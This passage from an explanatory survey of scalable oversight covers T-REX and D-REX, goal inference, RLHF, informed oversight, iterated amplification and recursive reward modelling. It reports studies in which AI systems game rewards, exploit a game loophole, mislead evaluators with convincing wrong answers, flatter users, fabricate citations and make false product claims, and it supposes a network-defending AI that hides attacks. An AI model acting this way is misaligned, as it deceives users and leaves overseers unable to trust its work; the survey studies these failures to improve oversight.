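The researchers compared thousands of short clips rather than whole performances to get more out of a few demonstrations. They hoped the network would find features that become more common as performance improves, and that a system could then show these features more than any demonstrator had.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, using 12 demonstrations per game. The demonstrations came from partly trained AI systems and were ranked by their real scores, but the researchers hid the on-screen score from the reward network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In the eighth game, Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored zero.

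T-REX also worked, though less well, with less ideal demonstrations and rankings. Given demonstrations by human novices, it significantly outperformed the best one in three of five games. Paid workers who watched pairs of videos and judged which was better were right about only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX trained on their rankings still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In simulated robot tasks, T-REX also worked without rankings, on the assumption that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones.

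T-REX's error in Pong shows the risk of extending a trend. Its reward network gave higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won. Among weak players, a longer game is presumably a less one-sided defeat, so length is a reasonable sign of quality, but this no longer holds for a player good enough to win quickly. T-REX still scored slightly better than the demonstrations, despite learning the wrong reward.

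### Making worse attempts automatically

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that removes the need for someone to provide a ranking by creating its own bad examples.

1. A system learns to imitate the demonstrator directly.
2. The imitator then performs the task with different amounts of noise. For example, at a noise level of 25% it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
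3. The method ranks these performances by noise level, on the assumption that more noise makes them worse.
4. T-REX learns a reward function from the ranking.
5. A new system trains by reinforcement learning to obtain that reward.

The method assumes only that the demonstrator does better than someone acting at random. The demonstrator probably wanted whatever disappears as noise increases, and was probably avoiding whatever becomes more common.

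Brown, Goo and Niekum tested D-REX on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, and it beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The table shows both methods' scores on the games. The two methods learned from different demonstrations, so each method's scores should be compared with those of its own demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
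|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

These figures somewhat overstate typical performance, because both papers report the best of three training runs. The largest gains were in Q*bert, where D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points and T-REX found a repeatable trick in which an enemy jumps off the edge. These are improvements only if the demonstrator wanted points rather than the game played as its designers intended, and we can't tell from the demonstrations which the demonstrator wanted.

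### When D-REX's theory guarantees an improvement

Brown, Goo and Niekum also proved a condition, their Theorem 1, under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation and the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. The learner beats the demonstrator if

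*J*(best) − *J*(demonstrator) > *g* + 2*e* / (1 − *γ*),

where

- *J*(best) and *J*(demonstrator) are the true returns of the best possible policy and of the demonstrations
- *g*, the feature gap, is the largest difference in any one feature between the discounted totals collected by the best policy and by the learned policy
- *e* is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation
- *γ* is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay.

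Suppose the discount is 0.9, the reward error is 0.01 and the feature gap is 0.3. An error of 0.01 at every step adds up to at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The learned reward could undervalue the best policy by 0.1 and overvalue the learned policy by 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Adding the feature gap gives 0.5. The learned policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most 0.5, so it is certain to beat any demonstrator who falls short by more. For scale, if every feature lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is about 10.

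Under the theorem, weak demonstrators are easier to beat than strong ones if the learner understands the goal equally well in both cases, but a very weak demonstrator may reveal less about the goal. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may also beat a demonstrator who is too close to the optimum to meet it. Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward, and researchers dispute whether demonstrations can reveal that at all.

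### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

In an essay on what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every possible situation. He argues that even then, nobody knows how to work out what the person wants.

More data normally make a model more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only predicts what the person would do, mistakes included. To do better, the system needs an account of human error to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano regards this account as the central part of the problem because it determines what the system will do differently from the person. He accepts that simple accounts of error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running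 a company.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *π* = *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

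The explanations in the table all predict exactly the same moves for a chess player who usually loses, but each would lead a machine to help the player in a different way.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Tries to win but overlooks threats | Play better chess |
| To make exactly these moves | Always succeeds | Repeat the moves, including the blunders |
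| Nothing | Follows habits that have no purpose | Anything |
| To lose | Does what someone who wanted to win, but overlooked threats, would do | Lose as quickly as possible |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to specify the player's moves. The second and third explanations contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the simplest possible. The fourth reverses both the goal and the planner of the first, which adds very little length, so we can't reliably tell a goal from its opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

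They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

More evidence does not reduce this problem, because the argument already assumes complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. But people regularly work out each other's goals, and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and think a machine might need only a few of them to infer the rest from data.

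### What rankings and questions add

T-REX and D-REX partly solve this problem by using rankings. If the losing chess player ranks a narrow defeat above a quick one, and a win above both, it is much harder to believe that they want nothing or want to lose. Brown, Goo and Niekum calculate that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, seven random, correct comparisons eliminate about 99% of the possible weightings, though they note that truly random comparisons are not available in practice.

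However, ranking is also a kind of behaviour. Someone could still maintain that the player wants to lose and ranks games backwards. Rankings help only if people's rankings reflect their goals better than their performances do. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though an easy one to accept for chess, where a poor player can tell who won. (People can also compare a machine's own attempts, in which case nobody has to demonstrate anything.)

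D-REX assumes instead that noise makes a performance worse. This is reasonable on average but not for every feature. D-REX can correct clumsiness, but a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time will be most common in the performances with the least noise, so D-REX would tend to treat it as part of the goal.

A person can also give the learner more information by teaching deliberately. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is for. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the human wants, and the human does best by helping it. Teaching and asking questions can both be good strategies, although neither is in the rules.

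In one example, a human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*. The human can make only two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose that *θ* is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. In an expert demonstration, which ignores the robot, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the human prefers staples, without knowing how strongly, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that expects to be taught will infer that the human values both about equally and will make 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the human's own items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

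The human in this example could never demonstrate making 90 staples, and doesn't need to. The demonstration that teaches the most also differs from the best performance of the task. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen goals, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that routes designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the goal than the routes an expert would have taken.

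These teachers were simulated, and the game avoids the identifiability problem by assuming that the human knows the reward and the robot knows how the human's choices depend on it. With a real person, the robot would also have to learn how choices depend on the reward, and a wrong guess would mislead it. If the human made one paperclip and one staple out of carelessness, and the robot took this for an expert demonstration, it would confidently draw the wrong conclusion.

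### What the demonstrators still have to supply

Pooling works only if the right answer is somewhere in the demonstrations, in a form the method can pick out. Voting requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong answer. Twenty correct experts in 100 can be enough if the other 80 disagree with each other, but 49 are too few if the other 51 agree on the same wrong answer. Selection can work with one knowledgeable person, if that person supplies most of the data on the question. Combination requires people who together know every part of the answer.

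A learner can infer the goal from less skilled demonstrators, because none of them has to succeed. But some attempts have to be better than others in ways that point towards success, and someone or something has to rank them correctly. Once the learner has the goal, it also has to be able to find better behaviour by trial and error.

Neither approach would help the overseer who wants a translation from Klingon. A hundred people who know no Klingon have no correct translations to pool. Their guesses would be about as good as random, so adding noise would not make them worse, and none of the hundred could say which guess was best. By contrast, in weak-to-strong generalisation, a capable model uses abilities it already has to outperform the less able supervisor who labelled its training data.

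## Judging the machine's attempts instead of demonstrating

An overseer who cannot perform a task may still recognise a good performance. Christiano and colleagues based their 2017 training method on this. The system makes attempts without being shown a demonstration, the overseer says which ones are better, and training makes attempts like those more common. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it has since become a standard stage in training language models.

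### Teaching a backflip by comparing clips

The method runs three processes at the same time.

1. The system acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more reward from a reward model.
2. A program takes pairs of clips from the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal or says that they can't be compared, in which case the method discards the pair.
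3. The reward model trains to predict the person's choices so far.

The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. A typical comparison took three to five seconds.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a reward and adds these up. It then predicts which of two clips the person will choose, using the same formula as T-REX, the Bradley–Terry model. If the clips' totals are *S*₁ and *S*₂, the person chooses the first clip with probability *P* = exp(*S*₁) / [exp(*S*₁) + exp(*S*₂)]. Only the gap between the totals matters, as with chess ratings. To allow for careless answers, the researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. This changes the prediction to 0.9*P* + 0.05, which never exceeds 95% however large the gap is.

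Suppose a robot is learning to do a backflip. In the first clip it leaves the ground and turns halfway over, and in the second it hops neatly on the spot. The reward model has seen few comparisons and gives the clips totals of 0.5 and 2, so *P* is about 18%, or 21% with the allowance for carelessness. The person prefers the half-turn. The model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice, −ln(0.214) ≈ 1.54, and training adjusts the model to reduce this error. If the new totals are 1.5 and 1, the probability rises to 61% and the error falls to 0.49. The robot now gets more reward for turning over in the air than for hopping, although nobody has told it how to move its joints.

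A simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour. They also tested the method on eight standard robot tasks, where most of the judges were contractors who had read only a sentence or two about the task. About 700 comparisons were enough for these robots to do nearly as well as robots trained on the true score.

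People have to keep judging the system's attempts throughout training. In one test, the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start. A system trained with it to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The judgments of early clips had covered only part of the goal, and the system kept pursuing that part in situations nobody had judged.

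### When judging is easier than doing

RLHF extends what an overseer can teach only if evaluating a piece of work is easier than producing it. The backflip easily meets this condition because everything that makes it good or bad is visible on the screen.

The condition failed in the Atari game Q*bert. The system eventually played nearly as well as one trained on the real score when a simulated judge always preferred the clip with more points, but with human judges it never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suggest that a second or two of Q*bert is confusing to watch. Plenty of people can beat the first level, so judging these clips was probably harder than giving a demonstration. Longer clips might have helped by giving the judges the context they lacked.

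Citations are harder to judge. A language model can write a plausible reference in an instant, but a rater can't tell whether the work exists without searching the literature. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) required test questions about publications that did not exist, and confirming that they did not exist took considerable effort. Naboulsi searched four databases of research papers and court cases for similar titles, rejected any partial match, and then used a program to compare each remaining candidate's meaning with the closest search results.

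### The informed oversight problem

Christiano calls the general difficulty informed oversight. Suppose the judge has all the information the machine has about whether an action is good. The machine can then best predict the judge's verdict by predicting the action's real quality, so good work is the best way to earn a high reward. But if the machine has information that the judge lacks, a bad action can still predictably earn approval, and training on the judge's verdicts will favour it.

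A judge who is more intelligent than the machine may still misjudge its actions, because the judge lacks the information in the computation that produced them.

In Christiano's example, a machine has to draw an original picture, but it takes an existing one and changes a few details. The machine needs only one source, while the judge, to establish that the result is original, would have to compare it with every picture the machine might have copied. At ten seconds per comparison, checking a million pictures would take nearly a year of eight-hour days. A more intelligent judge might work faster but would still have to check them all. If copying is easier than drawing and earns the same reward, a system that learns by trial and error will probably learn to copy.

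Imitation learning has the same difficulty. A classifier that has to tell the machine's pictures from a person's may not recognise a copy either. Letting it inspect the machine's computation would defeat the purpose, because that would immediately reveal which pictures the machine had made.

The stakes are higher when a machine defends a computer network. An overseer who rewards it whenever no attack is visible also rewards it for hiding attacks. Even an overseer who sees all the data crossing the network can miss an attack, because harmful data can look just like harmless data to someone who can't interpret it.

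An overseer could refuse to approve anything they don't understand. Christiano objects that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so a machine trained this way would lose to one whose developers were less strict. It is also unclear how to apply the rule, because almost any action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that they don't.

### Showing the judge how the work was made

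As a remedy, Christiano proposes transparency, which means letting the judge see how the machine arrived at its action. This is sometimes straightforward. If the machine looked up a stored painting while drawing, its designers can record which one and show it to the judge, who then needs to compare the drawing with one painting instead of a million.

But the machine may have memorised the painting during training. The painting's features are then spread across the machine's parameters, with no record of a lookup. The designers could train the machine to explain its work, for example by pointing out which training images its picture resembles. This is difficult because there is an enormous range of possible explanations and their usefulness is hard to measure. The two aims of the training also conflict, because an explanation that reveals the copying helps the judge but lowers the reward for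 the picture.

Explanations can also make judging worse. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ways to stop AI judges that handle both pictures and text from accepting wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations. Across ten judges, an instruction to decide conservatively raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone. Telling the judges to answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. The effects varied, and the conservative instruction slightly lowered one judge's rejection rate. People may respond differently from these AI judges, and answering the question first does not help an overseer who cannot do the task. Other proposals give the judge AI assistants (recursive reward modelling) or a second system that argues the opposite side (debate).

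The overseer of the contract translation might compare two English versions of the deposit clause, one saying "on termination" and the other "on termination for breach". Without knowing what *resolução* means, the overseer would probably choose the smoother version, and a reward model trained on such choices would learn to reward smooth English. The translation system may have learned the legal meaning from its training data, but the reward model would not reward it for conveying that meaning. A note from the system explaining the word would help less than a legal dictionary, because the overseer could not tell a correct note from one that was plausible but wrong.

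### What language models learn from approval

To apply RLHF to a language model, developers show a judge, which may be a person or another AI system, two responses to the same prompt and record which one the judge prefers. They usually train a reward model on these choices, although some methods train the language model on them directly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in language-processing research, notes that some widely used open datasets rely on AI judges and others on human raters. It also cites research showing that raters prefer longer responses, and that much of the measured improvement from this training comes from length.

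Raters also tend to prefer responses that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews the evidence for this and describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Users can often notice flattery and padding, but they are less likely to notice that a model has become better at defending wrong answers.

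Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on two tasks whose correct answers they already knew. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, which they could check by running their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

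The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from users' general preferences on a chatbot comparison website. For programming, they gave a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
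|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests, so the errors were not due to less effort. But these programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

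Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. These models became more accurate, and they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of this result. They found that the reward models for the question-answering task were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. The model being trained was given an extract so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer.

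Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but went back to the short extracts, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement needed the full passage. In the original experiment, the reward had risen while accuracy fell. This no longer happened even with the short extracts, so the choice of language model or the prompting must account for part of the original result.

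The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had also been cut short. Wen's team defended withholding the passage from the reward model, pointing out that human judges in earlier experiments could not read the whole story either.

The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about what happens when the source of the reward cannot check the work, a problem an overseer faces when the system knows more than they do. In the corrected experiment, the reward model could compare each argument with the story, and the same kind of training mostly taught the model to answer correctly.

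### False claims and invented sources

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI shopping assistant that had more information than its customers. In each scenario, a customer wanted a particular feature, such as a phone that supports 5G, but could see only the prices. The researchers controlled the assistant's information about the cheapest product. Before RLHF, the assistant claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the feature was missing, and 20.9% of cases where it had no information. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

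The researchers also used the probabilities the assistant gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate how likely it considered each claim to be true. These estimates changed much less than its claims did, so the training seems to have weakened the link between what the assistant represented as true and what it told customers. An AI judge classified the claims in this experiment. In separate checks, the researchers' AI judging matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of misleading statement.

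One remedy is to ask for the judgement later. *RLHS* (2025) describes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the assistant. A customer might learn that the phone has no 5G, for example, before saying how satisfied they are. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, this method gave users better results than immediate feedback and kept their satisfaction high. The simulation has to include the consequence that matters.

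Naboulsi found a similar pattern with citations, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The study compared openly available language models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources made post-trained models fabricate more, and this was not just because their answers were longer. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model based only on the surface features of citations. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

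These results don't prove that rewards for unchecked citations caused the fabrication, because the study never varied the reward. Models that had only learned to follow instructions might also invent sources when asked for them. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't.

### Judges who don't notice a swapped choice

The judgements may be less reliable than they look. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants didn't notice the swap 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Venus is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

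This suggests that a rater's explanation is poor evidence that they had a good reason for their choice. It doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were wrong, since people may choose sensibly and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose. Replacing people with AI judges did not reliably solve the problem. Nine of the fifteen models Wu tested almost always detected when someone calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, but most models gave up their choice under explicit social pressure.

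Wu then reversed some of the choices in the data and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of them lowered the usual measure of accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Reversing the closest choices did much more damage than reversing the clearest ones, and people are presumably least reliable when a choice is close. In the most extreme case, Wu reversed half of the choices, so the data contained no information about which responses people preferred. Wu used the resulting reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The more responses it had to choose from, the higher it scored the one it picked, but the responses it picked were no better than random ones.

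## Dividing the task into parts the overseer can handle

An overseer who can neither do a task nor judge the result may still be able to do parts of it. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano suggests that an AI system copy a human who has AI assistants, rather than an unaided human. The assistants learn the same way. As they improve, the human can do more with their help, so the system has something better to copy. Christiano calls this bootstrapping.

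A chess player, for example, might want assistants that can evaluate a move or pick out what matters in a position. The player must then demonstrate these jobs as well as the moves, so that the assistants can learn them. This approach suits tasks that leave time for consultation, such as board games, better than tasks like driving.

Christiano also warns that the human may add nothing. If the player only scores each move by a mechanical rule, a simple program could do the same, and the procedure becomes an ordinary form of reinforcement learning with the added expense of a person. The human matters more when a task has no score, because then only how the human uses the assistants shows what counts as a good result.

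### Iterated amplification as an algorithm

Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in their 2018 paper. The system, X, learns to answer questions. A human answers a question by asking several copies of X easier subquestions and combining the replies. As long as the human and the copies together do better than X alone, X can learn from their answers.

Human answers are expensive, so the method trains a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions the human would ask and how the human would combine the replies. Four processes run at the same time.

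1. The human answers a sample of questions with X's help, and a program records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to make the decisions the human would make.
3. H′ takes the human's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting questions and answers, and learns to give each answer directly, without asking subquestions.

As X improves, H′ and X together produce better answers, which X then learns from. H′ has to keep training too, because X's replies change. None of the four processes compares an answer with a known correct one.

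One of the paper's tasks shows how this works. It can be pictured as eight people who each hand any parcel they receive to one particular person. Person 1 hands parcels to person 3, who hands them to 5, who hands them to 2, who hands them to 8. The question is who has person 1's parcel after four passes. The human can look up where any single pass goes, but can ask only two questions before answering.

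In the first round, X is still untrained and gives random replies, so asking it where the parcel is after two passes does not help the human answer the four-pass question. But the human can answer two-pass questions without X, for example by looking up that person 1 passes to person 3 and person 3 passes to person 5. X trains on many answers like this, for many different groups of people, until it can answer two-pass questions itself.

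In the second round, the human asks X where person 1's parcel is after two passes, and X replies that person 5 has it. The human then asks where a parcel from person 5 is after two passes, and X replies that person 8 has it. The human answers "person 8", which is correct, and X trains on four-pass answers. Each further round doubles the number of passes. With an extra look-up for odd numbers, five rounds are enough for any number of passes below 64. (In the real procedure the rounds overlap, because all four processes run continuously.)

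The human never sees the complete list of who passes to whom, although X does. Christiano and colleagues hoped people could oversee work on a hundred-page document in the same way, by dividing a question about the whole document into questions about short extracts. The finished system does not have to follow the human's steps and may find a quicker method.

According to Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, if the process had unlimited data, computing power and training time, X would answer like an enormous tree of people, each of whom can pass subquestions to others, who can do the same.

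### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five toy tasks, using a hand-written program in place of the human. The table shows how many times they had to call this program.

| Task | What X had to work out | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up when the same shuffle is repeated | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
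| Union find | The label of the group to which a point belongs | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The total of all the entries that match a pattern | 10,000 |

A system trained in the usual way needed tens of millions of correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly, with about twice as much computation per question. X still trained on a huge number of answers, but H′ and X generated them. Only the examples of how to divide a question came from outside, and H′ could learn the simple rules for doing this from 6,000 to 24,000 examples, depending on the task.

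The experiments provide little evidence about people or real tasks. The program could always divide a question, never made a careless mistake, and always got correct information from its look-ups. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can divide interesting tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. They expected realistic tasks to need many more examples. The designers would also have to choose a set of training questions broad enough to include every kind of subquestion that might come up.

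### Recursive reward modelling

The human and the assistants can also judge an answer together instead of producing one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modelling, which starts with a task that people can judge unaided. Their verdicts train a reward model, which in turn trains an assistant. This assistant helps people judge a harder task, and their verdicts train a more capable assistant, which helps them judge an even harder task.

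Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing each attempt would take a person days. An assistant could summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can train the assistant by judging its work directly.

The approach depends on each stage of the work being easier to judge than to do. The list of checks also has to be complete, because the system may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. For example, if no assistant compares the novel with existing books, the system might earn a high reward by copying one. The paper suggests having one system propose a list of checks and another look for omissions.

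Recursive reward modelling is a form of iterated amplification in which the system learns by trial and error instead of copying the team's answers, so it is not limited to answers that the team could produce. As Hubinger points out, it can find ideas that no human would have had, provided that the team recognises them as good. Hubinger considers this a danger as well as an advantage, because it is hard to predict what a tree of such systems would do, whereas every answer in a purely imitative tree comes from a person.

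### Tests with people

More recent experiments have tested whether having an AI model divide a question into parts helps people answer it. In iterated amplification, the human divides the question instead.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 191 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into subtasks, answered them, and asked a person to answer those on which its confidence was below 80%. It then combined all the answers. Accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than that of unaided people on factual questions that required searching, 25 points higher on questions about long passages, and 18 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. These figures are rough because the 191 questions were spread across eight datasets.

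Accuracy did not rise on any of the three datasets about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think this is because the model broke down the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether the AI in it was being deceptive. A conversation may be deceptive even if no single part of it is.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger test with 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI. A Gemini model divided each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit these answers. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, the help lowered people's accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. Help of this kind also lowered their accuracy at spotting detailed plans for unsafe actions, from 89.7% to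 84.9%.

The overall improvement therefore came from questions on which people weren't needed. On one dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison is observational, so it does not establish that the help caused the change. It also tests only one way of sharing the work. If people had divided the questions themselves, or had answered every subtask before seeing the model's answer, they might have caught more of its mistakes.

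### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes a question is too broad for any one expert, and there is no obvious way to divide it. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such answers from experts in different fields to measure how often an AI system is right, without dividing the question itself.

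Yin and colleagues use questions with *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer, which they call a complementary label.

Let *A* be the system's true accuracy. When the system is right, it never chooses the answer that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so the system avoids the ruled-out answer with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). The overall chance of avoiding it is

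*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1).

Solving this for *A* gives the estimate

*Â* = (*K* − 1)*q̂* − (*K* − 2),

where *q̂* is how often the system avoided the ruled-out answer in the sample. With four possible answers, a system that avoids it 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

A complementary label, which identifies one wrong option, contains less information than a correct answer. Estimating a system's accuracy as precisely as *n* correct answers would allow takes *n*(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) complementary labels, where *K* is the number of options per question and *A* is the system's accuracy. For a system that is 70% accurate on questions with four options, that is about 386 labels for every 100 correct answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 7,100.

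In experiments on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, 300 complementary labels gave an average accuracy estimate of 77.0%, close to the 78.0% measured on the full set, but the estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points across three runs. Adding complementary labels to a limited number of correct answers gave an estimate of 78.0% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, only slightly lower than the 1.7 points from the correct answers alone. On a task of sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, estimated accuracy was 10.8% using complementary labels alone and 19.4% using correct answers.

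Yin and colleagues also used the labels as a training signal for two programs that search for good ways to organise a language model's work on a problem. On three sets of questions, the resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones. However, for each program, they reported the better result from two ways of scoring with the labels.

No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the labels from answers they already knew, so the results don't reflect the mistakes and doubts of real experts. The method also requires multiple-choice questions whose options match the experts' fields. It estimates how often a system is right but doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

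### Whether hard tasks can be divided

Iterated amplification depends on the decomposability assumption that a human can coordinate several copies of a system to do better than one copy. Hubinger questions this assumption because some problems may require a flash of insight, which a tree of people passing each other subquestions may be unable to have.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the division doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies of X do only 10% better than one, X can learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so the method can handle tasks that a human team could not do in parallel. They also have no careers or rivalries to manage. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite lacking these advantages. To compare two designs for a transit system, for instance, copies of X could separately estimate costs, forecast demand and look for risks, and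 a human could weigh the results.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that dividing a fuzzy task often leaves subtasks that are also fuzzy. For example, deciding whether a new AI system is safe might require judging how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree about that. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often this is true of alignment research an open question.

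### Whether errors accumulate

In the parcel example, suppose X answers two-pass questions correctly 99% of the time. A four-pass answer needs two correct two-pass answers, so it is right about 98% of the time. If X learned these mistakes and nothing corrected them, its accuracy would fall to about 85% on 32-pass questions.

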